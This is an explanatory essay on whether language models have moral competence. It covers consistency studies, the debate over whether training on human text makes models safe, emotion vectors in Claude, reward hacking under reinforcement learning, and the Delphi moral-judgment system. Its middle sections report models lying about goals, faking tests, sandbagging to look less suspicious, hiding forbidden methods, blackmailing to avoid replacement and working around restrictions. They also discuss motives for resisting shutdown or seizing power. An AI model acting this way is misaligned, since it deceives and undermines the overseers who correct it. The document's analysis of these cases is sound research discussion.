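A model that applies a norm should reach the same verdict when only the wording or layout changes. Its judgments should also be transitive, meaning that if it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C. Otherwise, no ranking of the options by wrongness can account for its choices.

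*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models by asking which of two briefly described acts was worse. The acts violated seven different principles, including physical care, loyalty and sanctity. The study repeated the test at six levels of severity and with the two options in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

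In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices the model favored formed a single consistent ranking. The model followed its ranking with a probability of at least 90 percent on every pair in only 8 sets. The researchers also applied a looser standard, under which a model could draw on several rankings, as a person might who sees a question differently on different days. Only 13 sets met it.

Thirty-six sets out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven acts make 21 pairs, and if a coin flip settled each pair, the chance of a consistent ranking would be 7!/2²¹, or about 1 in 416. But a consistent ranking may have nothing to do with morality. A model that always named whichever act came first could produce a perfectly consistent ranking if the pairs were laid out suitably.

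Reversing the order of the options exposes habits of this kind. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the reversal changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. This figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because even a swap of two neighboring acts counts as a change, but some changes were drastic. In one set, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven acts before the reversal and as the second least bad after it.

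Averaging hid nearly all of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity and order, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical care violations worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study also ranked these two worst and least bad. The average does reflect a tendency, since physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 consistent rankings, but a user gets only one answer to one wording. The models also had to choose without reasoning first, and they might do better if they could.

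*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models by putting them in charge of simulated tasks. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has instructions to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will allow a harmful spill. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes and ran every combination 100 times. Paraphrasing shouldn't change a model's choice. Raising the stakes may shift the choice in one direction, but it shouldn't make the model switch back and forth.

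No model behaved coherently across all three scenarios. In the most extreme case, paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points, with the stakes held constant. The researchers chose dilemmas in which either option was defensible, where small changes in wording may matter most. Even so, a model that almost always acts under one wording and almost never under another is not applying a norm to the facts, since the facts are the same in both.

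Consistency alone is also easy to achieve, since an agent that never intervened would give the same response to every paraphrase and every level of stakes. To catch such an agent, Libert and colleagues added versions in which everyone affected and every relevant authority favored the same option, so that an agent that ignored the situation would sometimes choose wrongly. They present their conditions as a minimum, since a model could meet them while consistently applying a bad norm.

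### Whether choices match the stated reasons

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. In one, a man considers stealing a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. Language models sorted the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 percent of the answers, compared with roughly 20 percent among people. About half of people reason at stage 4, which puts rules and social order first.

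Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism". High-stage answers alone are weak evidence for this, because a model could learn both the language and the reasoning from philosophy texts. Better evidence is that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that the study classed as lower-stage.

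This applied only to some of the models. Across all 13, reasons and choices were strongly associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1. Assigning a choice to a stage is also questionable, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons. A man might make the same choice not to steal the drug because he fears prison or because he respects property on principle.

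Even when a model's reasons agree with its choice, they may not have produced it. Kasat and colleagues cite experiments in which models' explanations left out the features that had swayed their answers. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a finding that the reasons models give before answering a moral question differ in kind from those they give afterward. A model's explanation therefore needs checking against its choices in other cases.

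### People imitate and rationalize too

Children learn to say sorry before they understand why, and adults often reach a verdict first and look for reasons later. If imitation and rationalization ruled out moral competence, few people would have it. In the Stanford slides, a student makes the same point by asking whether we could prove moral competence in humans by the standard that Haas and colleagues set for models.

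This is a sound reply to arguments about where a model's norms came from. Learning a norm from text doesn't prevent anyone from applying it, just as learning addition from a textbook doesn't prevent anyone from adding new numbers. The reply also shows that unfaithful explanations can't settle the question. But moral competence, as Haas and colleagues use the term, depends on what the judge responds to in reaching a verdict, not on how the judge learned the norm. Someone who learned not to lie by copying their parents can still tell that keeping a surprise party secret is different. A model that can't tell the difference lacks an ability that person has, even if both began by imitating.

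It is less clear that models do worse than people overall, because few of these studies gave people the same test. Kilov and colleagues did, with mixed results. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which people's moral choices were transitive, but note that people, like models, sometimes reverse a moral choice when the order or framing changes. The argument-reconstruction test has no human scores.

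Behavior across related cases can show whether a person or a machine applies a norm or only reproduces it. In an invented example, a hotel cleaner finds a ring a guest left behind, and the norm is to return what belongs to someone else.

| Change to the case | A model that applies the norm | A model that reproduces familiar text |
|---|---|---|
| The cleaner becomes a technician on a space station, and the ring a departed colleague's memory crystal. | Still says to return it. | May miss that the case is the same. |
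| The guest left a note giving the ring to the cleaner. | Says the cleaner may keep it. | May still say to return it, as stories about lost rings usually do. |
| The cleaner finds the ring on a Tuesday. | Gives the same verdict. | May change its verdict with the wording. |
| The model runs the hotel's lost-property desk, and its performance score rises when it sells unclaimed items. | Contacts the guest, if it also follows the norm. | May praise honesty and sell the ring. |

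The lost-property desk tests conduct as well as understanding, since a model could judge every version of the story correctly and still sell the ring. Whether training a model in ethical reasoning improves its conduct is a further empirical question.

If a model handled every such variation, including ones no writer had thought of, there would be little point in insisting that it only reproduced text, though one could still ask whether it cared about the guest. But testers can try only a sample of cases, and each case they publish may end up in a later training corpus. The insemination case was published in February 2026, so newer models may have been trained on both the case and its answer.

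## Does training on human text make AI systems safer by default?

Some researchers think that training on human writing improves a model's conduct as well as its knowledge, so the model is less likely to recognize a norm and then break it. They are claiming that resembling people causes good behavior, which experiments can test. The evidence supports a modest version of this view. Models learn human concepts from the text, some of those concepts affect what they do, and developers can build on the better ones. But models also learn how people cheat, threaten and cover up, and later training can reward them for doing the same.

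### The argument for alignment by default

Harry Law makes the optimistic case in *Alignment By Default?*, a 2026 Cosmos Institute essay. Earlier writing on AI risk usually imagined a machine that pursued an objective with more than human skill. If its designers got the objective slightly wrong, the result could be catastrophic, and greater intelligence would not prevent it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any ultimate goal. Law accepts this as a point of logic, but he thinks it misleads people about language models, because developers trained them to predict human writing instead of building them around a hand-written objective.

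That writing is full of judgments. Someone who makes a promise takes on a commitment, someone who accuses a colleague expects an answer, and someone who offers an excuse admits that there was a standard to meet. To predict what follows an excuse, a model must represent these relations in some form. Even from a post complaining about taxes, it learns a little about what people resent and how others reply. Over a whole corpus, the model acquires what Law calls a normative prior, a rough sense of what people do, which answers count as reasonable, and how ideas such as help and harm relate.

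Law also doubts that a language model could know these norms and be indifferent to them. The meaning of a word depends on how people use it, so a model that learns what "please" means has to learn when people say it and what they expect in return. Producing sensible language therefore largely means following such norms.

This is the least secure step in the argument. A con artist also has to know how promises work, or the victims would notice something wrong. A fluent model will make promises that sound like promises, but it may not keep them. Law concedes that command of basic conventions may not bring a commitment to fairness or honesty, although he suspects that the two are continuous.

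The argument is more convincing as an account of post-training. Law accepts the idea, from the persona selection model, that post-training mainly selects among possibilities that pretraining created. As a sign of this narrowing, he cites the finding that base models predict people better in long games. He also cites a 2024 study that used compression theory to show that models tend to drift back toward their pretraining behavior when something removes or contradicts their post-training. For Law, this shows how much pretraining contributes, but it is less reassuring about safety, because pretraining behavior reflects the full range of what people write.

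Law concludes that we should expect partial alignment by default. He doesn't claim that good models are hard to misuse, and he says that models "inherit all of us", not only our better side. Another essay called *Alignment By Default* is more cautious, giving present methods about a 10 percent chance of producing aligned AI without a further breakthrough in alignment. It argues that this is still a better bet than many elaborate proposals.

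### What would count against it

Law anticipates the objection that no evidence could refute a theory that credits pretraining with every good result and treats every bad one as an exception. He names two observations that would refute his account. One is that the framing of a prompt doesn't affect how far a base model tends toward human behavior. The other is that post-training could align an agent that had learned from nothing human (no language, demonstrations or human reward signals) as readily as it aligns a language model.

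The framing test is too easy to pass. Any working base model will continue a letter of condolence differently from a threat, as both Law and people who fear AI expect. Passing the test shows that the model represents human norms, which hardly anyone disputes.

Comparing a language model with an agent that has learned nothing from people is a harder test, but the result would be difficult to interpret. The agent would not know what honesty is, so developers would struggle to make it honest. Their struggle would show that human text makes it easier to tell a model what they want, but not whether the model is disposed to do it.

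Law's essay makes a third, more useful prediction that better pretraining alone should bring some improvement in conduct, because a larger model learns a more detailed picture of human norms. Newer models tend to behave better, but developers usually improve the data, the post-training and the safeguards at the same time. Researchers could separate these causes by giving identical post-training to base models that differ only in size or pretraining data, then comparing how the models behave in situations the post-training did not cover.

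### The argument from alien drives

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take nearly the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In one part of the book's online supplement, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they accept that current models are helpful to most people most of the time. But they argue that training can reward only the behavior that developers see, and that many different drives could produce helpful behavior under ordinary conditions. A model's drives might coincide with helpfulness only until its circumstances change, just as our ancestors' desires reliably led to children until people invented contraception.

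So we should look at how a model behaves in strange or stressful situations to find out what drives it. Yudkowsky and Soares list some worrying cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked tests on hard coding problems, and one user found that it apologized when caught, then cheated again in places harder to spot. Other cases are merely odd. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled *Minecraft* players into a small box to protect them from threats, and conversations between models have turned into gibberish.

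*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* also argues that predicting people doesn't make a model resemble them on the inside. It returns to Yudkowsky's actress, who now learns to predict each of the drunks in a particular bar. This doesn't make her drunk. If it did, she would start to confuse one drunk with another, and training that rewarded accurate predictions would make her sober again. By the same reasoning, a model that learned to speak like the kindest people who ever wrote would still be acting.

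The comparison works for drunkenness because drunkenness makes predictions less accurate. Kindness has no such effect, so training a model for accuracy neither discourages nor encourages it. The assistant character sends the emails and writes the code, so we need to know what determines its actions, whatever lies behind the character.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model can know what is right without caring about it, and their evidence is conversations in which chatbots encouraged users' delusions. According to *AI-Induced Psychosis*, the chatbots seemed to know better, and they did this even as developers tried to stop them. When asked about such behavior in the abstract, models answer that it is harmful. So a model's moral knowledge doesn't reliably control what it does hours into a conversation with a vulnerable person. The reason is less clear. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the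 model may have trouble using its knowledge in that setting. Another possible cause is post-training on the approval of raters, who can reward flattery, and this explanation doesn't require anything very alien in the model.

### Are the faults human?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the main cases on the list are "distinctly human, not alien". The three run Mechanize, an AI company that critics accuse of endangering the world. One case is Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, and they point out that Hitler was a real person. They also stress that such behavior is rare in both chatbots and people.

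They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every weight in the network. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, describes another difference between evolution and AI training in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). Evolution could not have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of genes until recently. A language model already has the concepts of honesty and helpfulness before post-training begins, so post-training can turn them into motives. Carlsmith says only that this makes human-like motives more likely.

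Law finds human faults in newer models too. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos had once apparently done worse on a test than it could have, to look less suspicious. In another case, after a rejection, it attacked the model that was grading its work. In rare cases, it found an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. To Law, this looks like a desperate professional taking shortcuts. He interprets everyday complaints about models overselling unfinished work the same way. He suggests remedies that work on employees, such as clearer instructions, better review and rewards for admitting partial failure.

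These faults are weaker evidence for the optimists' view than they seem. The boat-racing agent that circled for points also exploited a flaw in its scoring, and it was never trained on text. A system can learn to cheat simply because cheating is rewarded. Similarly, hiding a forbidden method helps with almost any goal, human or not. Both theories predict these behaviors, so observing them does little to help us decide between the two. The *Minecraft* box and the gibberish fit the alien account better, though an overprotective helper somewhat resembles a person.

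Even a human fault can be dangerous in a system that can break into computers. One reader of Barnett and colleagues commented that a single superintelligent human would also pose a high risk of disaster, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. Remedies designed for employees may also work less well on models. Many employees are honest partly because they fear losing their job or reputation, and a review only helps if the reviewer can see what went wrong.

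### Learning from good behavior as well as bad

Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat each bad incident as evidence that alignment is hard but don't update when a model behaves well in an unfamiliar situation. Under probability theory, if bad behavior in such a situation would make it more likely that alignment is hard, good behavior must make it less likely, though possibly only slightly.

Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is hard. Suppose also that 60 percent of new models will have a serious incident if it is hard, and 20 percent will if it is easy. By Bayes' rule, an incident in a new model should raise our estimate that alignment is hard to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent. By the same rule, a new model without an incident should lower it to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or about 33 percent.

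Suppose that incidents are rare in either case because developers train so hard for pleasant behavior, with a probability of 2 percent if alignment is hard and 1 percent if it is easy. An incident still raises the estimated probability that alignment is hard to 67 percent, but one well-behaved model lowers it only to 49.7 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that this is their position, since they call language models noisy evidence because models have had so much training to seem friendly. But after a hundred independent models without an incident, the estimate would fall to about 27 percent.

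Barnett and colleagues make a related point with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. However, the comparison relies on our knowing a great deal about people, which is how we know that most who share cookies are being friendly. The dispute is over how much of that knowledge applies to a language model, and the model's friendly words alone can't settle it.

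### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations of 171 emotions, including calm and desperation. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each emotion and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. To find the pattern for an emotion, they averaged the activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also filtered out variation that occurs in neutral text, and called the resulting patterns emotion vectors.

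The vectors respond to meaning as well as to particular words. When a user reports taking Tylenol and asks for advice, the "afraid" vector grows more active as the stated dose rises to a dangerous level, although little else in the message changes.

The vectors also affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to pick between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, like a chess rating. They then "steered" the model by adding a vector to its internal activity while it read some of the options. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those options by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an option that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen 77 percent of the time. Adding "hostile" lowered the scores by 303 points, which would reduce that option's chance of being chosen from 50 to 15 percent.

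Anthropic's summary of the research reports similar effects on misconduct. In tests, an early, unreleased version of the model worked as an email assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Steering the model toward desperation raised that rate, and steering it toward calm lowered it. Steering toward desperation also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that had no honest solution. In some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have seen no sign of pressure.

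According to Anthropic, the model inherited these vectors from pretraining, and post-training changed when they become active. For example, gloomy and reflective states became stronger, while enthusiasm and exasperation became weaker. This is close to what Law's theory predicts, since post-training adjusted states the model had already learned from human writing. The vectors that track a character's feelings in a story also influence the model's own choices when it acts as the Assistant, which is a problem for the view that human concepts are only part of a model's knowledge.

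The results give less support to the claim that this inheritance makes models safe, because an inherited concept made blackmail more likely in these tests. The method also began with a list of human emotion words, so it could find only representations that people have names for and would have missed a powerful drive unlike anything in human psychology. Carlsmith gives a reason not to rule out such a drive. In work on scheming by Apollo Research and OpenAI, a model deciding whether to cheat filled its reasoning with phrases such as "they parted illusions", which Carlsmith finds creepy but hard to interpret.

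### Human-like motives and safe ones

Human motives may not be safe in an AI system either. Carlsmith points out that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. A model that had absorbed this attitude might resist being shut down or retrained, which developers want it to accept. In a talk in December 2025, he added that an AI's situation would be very strange for a person, and that some safety measures would be wrong to use on people. A human-like character might respond to those measures as a person would.

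Carlsmith also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares set the wrong standard. They argue that an AI with slightly wrong values would, if it became powerful enough, create a world that is worthless to us. He accepts this for an AI that takes over the world and pursues its long-term goals without limit. But by that reasoning, even an AI with perfect values would take over, since it could do more good in charge. Carlsmith instead wants developers to build an AI that follows instructions and doesn't "go rogue", for example by resisting shutdown, escaping its developers' control or seizing power.

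In Carlsmith's framework, whether an AI goes rogue depends on four things: how much it wants the power it could gain, how satisfied it is with the best permitted option, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many strange drives will have at least one that is impossible to satisfy, so a powerful AI will always want more. Carlsmith thinks this shows only that the AI would have some reason to seize power, which other motives could outweigh, especially if developers keep a takeover difficult.

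The motive Carlsmith considers most important is a refusal to take certain kinds of action. An honest person won't lie today even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies next week. Someone trying to minimize their total number of lies would tell the one today. Similarly, an AI of the kind Carlsmith wants would obey an order to shut down, even though it could follow many more instructions if it stayed on.

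Such a refusal might work even if it isn't quite like a human's. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference matters only if the AI meets one of those cases and does something catastrophic as a result. He compares this to software that recognizes cats. Slight changes to a picture that would never fool a person can make the software misclassify it, so its concept of a cat must differ from ours, but it is still reliable enough for ordinary use.

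An audience member pointed out a weakness in the comparison. An AI with a difficult goal searches through possible plans and may find the rare ones that its concept of honesty wrongly permits, whereas cat-recognition software doesn't search for pictures that will fool it. Carlsmith's essay covers a similar danger, that an AI barred from one route to power will find the nearest route that nobody has barred. Replying at the talk, he suggested that using honesty to filter out bad actions is less dangerous than searching for the most honest action possible, though he admits that the filter would have to be robust. He also thinks that relying on strange minds more intelligent than ours to refuse power would be extremely dangerous, partly because their behavior would be harder to predict.

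Carlsmith is right that "human-like" and "safe" are different properties, and developers can test directly for the refusals he describes. But his approach depends on models that behave well in tests also behaving well in situations where they could do serious damage.

### What later training changes

Experiments on post-training give mixed evidence about whether good behavior carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although the training was about other people's problems. We would expect this if the models already had a general concept of decent conduct that training could strengthen. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Models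 trained this way may have learned the answers without learning the norm, which would be another instance of the facsimile problem.

Text about AI systems also affected models. Kutasov and colleagues found that it helped to train models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Claude Opus 4's sudden interest in paperclips suggests that stories in which AIs behave badly can affect models too. But the experiments with chosen documents don't show how much the AI stories in an ordinary corpus matter. Anthropic proposes going further and choosing pretraining text that shows people staying calm under pressure.

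Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If pretraining supplied a complete good character and post-training only had to select it, we would expect the effects to spread more widely. The two reports are compatible, because some kinds of training can generalize even if most don't. Together they suggest that what models learn from human text helps when developers find the right way to use it, but that developers often fail to find it.

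Reinforcement learning could also weaken what models inherit from human text. Law limits his argument to systems that learn by predicting human text, which he contrasts with agents that learn everything from a reward. Current models combine the two, since developers also train them to solve problems that software can check. The reward formula multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), so the reward dominates when β is small.

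Suppose a coding agent can't make its program work. It can say so, which earns a reward of 0, or rig the tests, which fools the checking software and earns a reward of 1. If the base model, having learned from mostly honest programmers, would rig the tests once in a thousand attempts, the odds of cheating after training are exp(1/β) to 999. If cheating were ten times rarer in the base model, the odds would be exp(1/β) to 9,999.

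| β | Cheating, if the base rate is 1 in 1,000 | Cheating, if the base rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 69% |

A better corpus cuts the odds of cheating by a factor of ten at every level of β, while the effect of the reward grows exponentially as β falls. When β is low enough, the flaw in the checking software matters more than the honesty of the programmers in the corpus. If the software caught and penalized cheating, the reward and the corpus would both make cheating less likely.

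There is evidence that real models shift in this way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run and taught each one that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run favored the rewarded behavior more. The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how a finished product would behave. But it does show that reinforcement learning can move a model trained on human text away from serving the people it works for and toward whatever scores well.

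Some failures also occur outside such experiments. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. This behavior could reflect humanlike impatience or alien drives. In either case, the model lacked the reliable disposition to stop that Carlsmith wants developers to secure.

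## Can a model that predicts moral opinion avoid prescribing it?

Developers can train a model directly on people's moral judgments instead of hoping that it picks up good conduct from ordinary text. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put such a model, Delphi, online. Anyone could type in an act and get back a verdict such as "it's rude". Delphi's makers said that it only predicted what people would judge. Critics replied that a machine can't tell someone "it's wrong" without prescribing. They were largely right about Delphi, though more because of how people use a prediction than because of its wording.

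### How Delphi worked

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model with 11 billion weights trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. Most of the judgments came from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. The collection holds fewer separate opinions than its size suggests, because about 1.45 million entries derive from one dataset of 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "running the blender at 5 a.m. is rude." The researchers produced these entries from the rules by negating them, turning them into questions and adding details of the situation.

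Delphi sorted each act as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and added a short phrase. It often handled small changes of context well. For example, it labeled killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong".

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented the project again in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They report that Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8 percent of entries it had not trained on. General models given no examples scored between 60.2 percent (GPT-3) and 79.5 percent (GPT-4).

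The comparison favors Delphi, which had trained on nearly 1.4 million entries from the same collection, while the general models were first tested without examples of the crowdworkers' answers. Thirty examples raised GPT-3's score to 82.8 percent, closing more than two-thirds of the gap with Delphi. The headline figure is also lenient, because it counts written answers that other crowdworkers found plausible. When Delphi had to distinguish good acts from merely permissible ones, it matched the recorded labels 80.4 percent of the time.

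Social media users began posting Delphi's mistakes almost immediately, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022). Its developers then labeled the website more clearly as a research demonstration and updated the software to stop racist and sexist verdicts. People went on to submit more than four million queries.

### Whose morality it described

Jiang and colleagues call their approach bottom-up and descriptive, unlike approaches that start from principles such as Kant's. They argue that AI systems struggle to apply abstract rules when the rules conflict, as when a lie would spare someone's feelings. They also think that learning from many people's judgments reduces the influence of the researchers' own values. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing the judgments in it.

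Jiang and colleagues were inspired by a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. A philosopher would present many moral cases to various people and look for principles that explain the pattern in their judgments. Rawls never carried it out, and Jiang and colleagues see crowdsourcing and neural networks as a way to do so at scale. But Rawls wanted only the considered judgments of competent people, and he hoped the resulting principles would help to settle what is right. The judgments used to train Delphi were collected without his restrictions on who should judge and how carefully.

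Delphi's answers matched the moral views of a narrow group fairly well. Fraser and colleagues gave it psychologists' questionnaires about moral outlook. Its answers ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty, the pattern typical of American liberals, and personal autonomy above religion and community, as younger Americans tend to. They endorsed every statement about treating everyone's welfare equally and rejected every suggestion that harming someone can serve a greater good. These rankings are rough because, on one questionnaire, Delphi's answers agreed with every statement as originally worded, so the researchers had to measure how firmly they rejected milder and milder denials.

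Outside that group it was less reliable. Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

### "Most respondents called this wrong" and "this is wrong"

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, deny that a system like Delphi can be merely descriptive. They point out that, at best, its training reproduces the judgments a poll of the same population would have found at the same time. A sociologist could use such a tool to study that population. But calling an act wrong ranks it below the alternatives, so a system that outputs "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its makers say.

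"Most respondents called this wrong" doesn't mean the same thing as "this is wrong", because someone can accept the first and deny the second without contradiction. Delphi's website printed statements of the second kind, although its training supplied evidence for the first kind.

Better wording would remove part of the problem. "Of 100 American crowdworkers, 55 called this wrong" prescribes no more than a newspaper poll does. So Talat and colleagues go too far when they say that providing a moral judgment is normative "regardless of context", since an actor who says "it's wrong" on stage prescribes nothing. But the wording would have to include the numbers as well as the source. A model that learns to predict those 100 answers will give "wrong" a probability of about 55 percent. If the software prints only the most likely answer, users see "it's wrong" every time, just as they would for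 an act that 99 of the 100 condemned.

The wording would also have to specify what kind of judgment the crowdworkers made. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi returned "you shouldn't" for both drinking coffee if you are Mormon and drinking coffee if you are pregnant. The first answer reflects a religious rule and the second medical advice, and neither is clearly a moral judgment.

Careful wording makes no difference when software acts on the prediction. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to select the most approved sentences while another model wrote stories, and other researchers used it to steer an agent away from harmful actions in a text-based game. Nobody reads a verdict in these cases, and the predicted approval of American crowdworkers determines what happens. Delphi therefore works as a norm even if every description of it is factual.

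Talat and colleagues also argue that an average of opinions is not an ethics. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come very close because high guesses offset low ones, and a scale can confirm the result. Moral mistakes need not cancel out. Talat and colleagues cite hostility toward Roma people, which the majority shares in some parts of Europe, and the defense of slavery in the nineteenth century. A model trained on opinions from those places and times would have repeated these views. Treating its output as correct because it reflects what people believed would be a form of what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy.

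Societies have often corrected widely held moral views through dissent. Talat and colleagues think Delphi leaves no room for dissent, and they call this "populism without democracy". A survey can record conflicting answers, but a system that gives a single verdict has to override some of them. The people it overrides have nobody to argue with, because no crowdworker judged the new case and the makers say they don't endorse the answer.

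### Adding rules to the crowd

Jiang and colleagues accept that a crowd can share a prejudice. They propose adding top-down constraints to the bottom-up model. This resembles Rawls's later method of reflective equilibrium, in which we revise principles and particular judgments in light of each other.

To test Delphi for prejudice, its developers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people into 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of them, and with about 6 percent of those about economic groups such as the poor and the homeless. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, disagreement fell to 0.2 percent. The original wording can also mean that poor people actually enjoy the right, and Delphi seems to have learned something about the difference between the two meanings.

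One remedy, Delphi+, added training data. Crowdworkers checked Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the public, most of them about gender, race or other identities. After training on the corrected answers, Delphi+ disagreed with 0.7 percent of the original statements and 0.1 percent of the "should" statements. The researchers chose which gaps to fill, but crowdworkers still supplied the answers.

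The other remedy, DelphiHYBRID, added ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. It splits a description into parts, paraphrases it, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It adds the verdicts that Gert's rules imply, discards verdicts until the remaining ones conflict as little as possible, and takes a majority vote. By itself, Delphi rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. The hybrid also used the verdict on "mass genocide" and the rule against killing, and rated the act as bad. The hybrid was 3.7 percent more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public but 2 percent less accurate on the Norm Bank.

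These repairs help, but making them concedes much of the critics' argument. If crowdworkers really doubt that homeless people have certain rights, a model that predicts their doubt describes their opinion accurately. Jiang and colleagues can call the prediction an error only because they assume that everyone has every right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That assumption is reasonable, but it is normative and did not come from the crowdworkers.

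The accuracy figures for the hybrid have the opposite weakness, because the correct answer to each difficult query was whatever most of five annotators said. The figures measure whether the rules bring the system closer to the majority's opinion, so they can't show whether the rules correct that opinion where it is mistaken. The 2 percent loss on the Norm Bank might include cases in which the rule was right.

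Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a purely bottom-up system is right only when its data happen to be good. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016 and soon repeated their abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Olson proposes a test in which a system is trained on ordinary judgments, then on a second set that reverses them. The system should change its views on conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, but keep its views on hitting people with a bat, so the crowd's latest opinion is not the standard. He admits that the system still gets its fixed principles from the engineers. If they chose badly, a system that passed would resist correction as firmly as it resists bad influences.

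### Asking about facts and asking about rules

The hybrid infers a verdict from features of the act, such as whether it kills or causes pain. People who judge an act's features give different answers from people who judge whether it violates a rule, even though judging features seems a natural way to apply a rule.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple rules for clothing at an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each setting, the researchers collected judgments of 2,000 photographs or comments. For each item, 20 people who had not seen the rule said which of the features were present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person reported any. Another 20 people read the rule and said whether the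 item broke it.

The two methods ought to agree, but the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 points for meals and dogs. The people who judged only features were usually harsher. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5 percent of the comments and 37.8 percent of the meals, and the other two settings fell in between. The difference persisted when the researchers told the people judging features about the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school.

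Models trained on the two kinds of label differed in the same way. Those trained on feature labels were less accurate at predicting whether people would see a violation, and they predicted too many violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when an answer could harm someone. A little arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose a person thinks there is a probability p that a dog counts as large. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person should answer "large" whenever p is above 50 percent. Now suppose that a false accusation is c times as bad as a missed violation. Accusing has an expected cost of c(1 − p), and not accusing has an expected cost of p, so the person should accuse only if

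p > c / (1 + c)

If c is 3, the threshold is 75 percent. Someone who is 60 percent sure will call the dog large and still say that its owner has not broken the rule. Neither answer is a mistake, because the two questions have different stakes.

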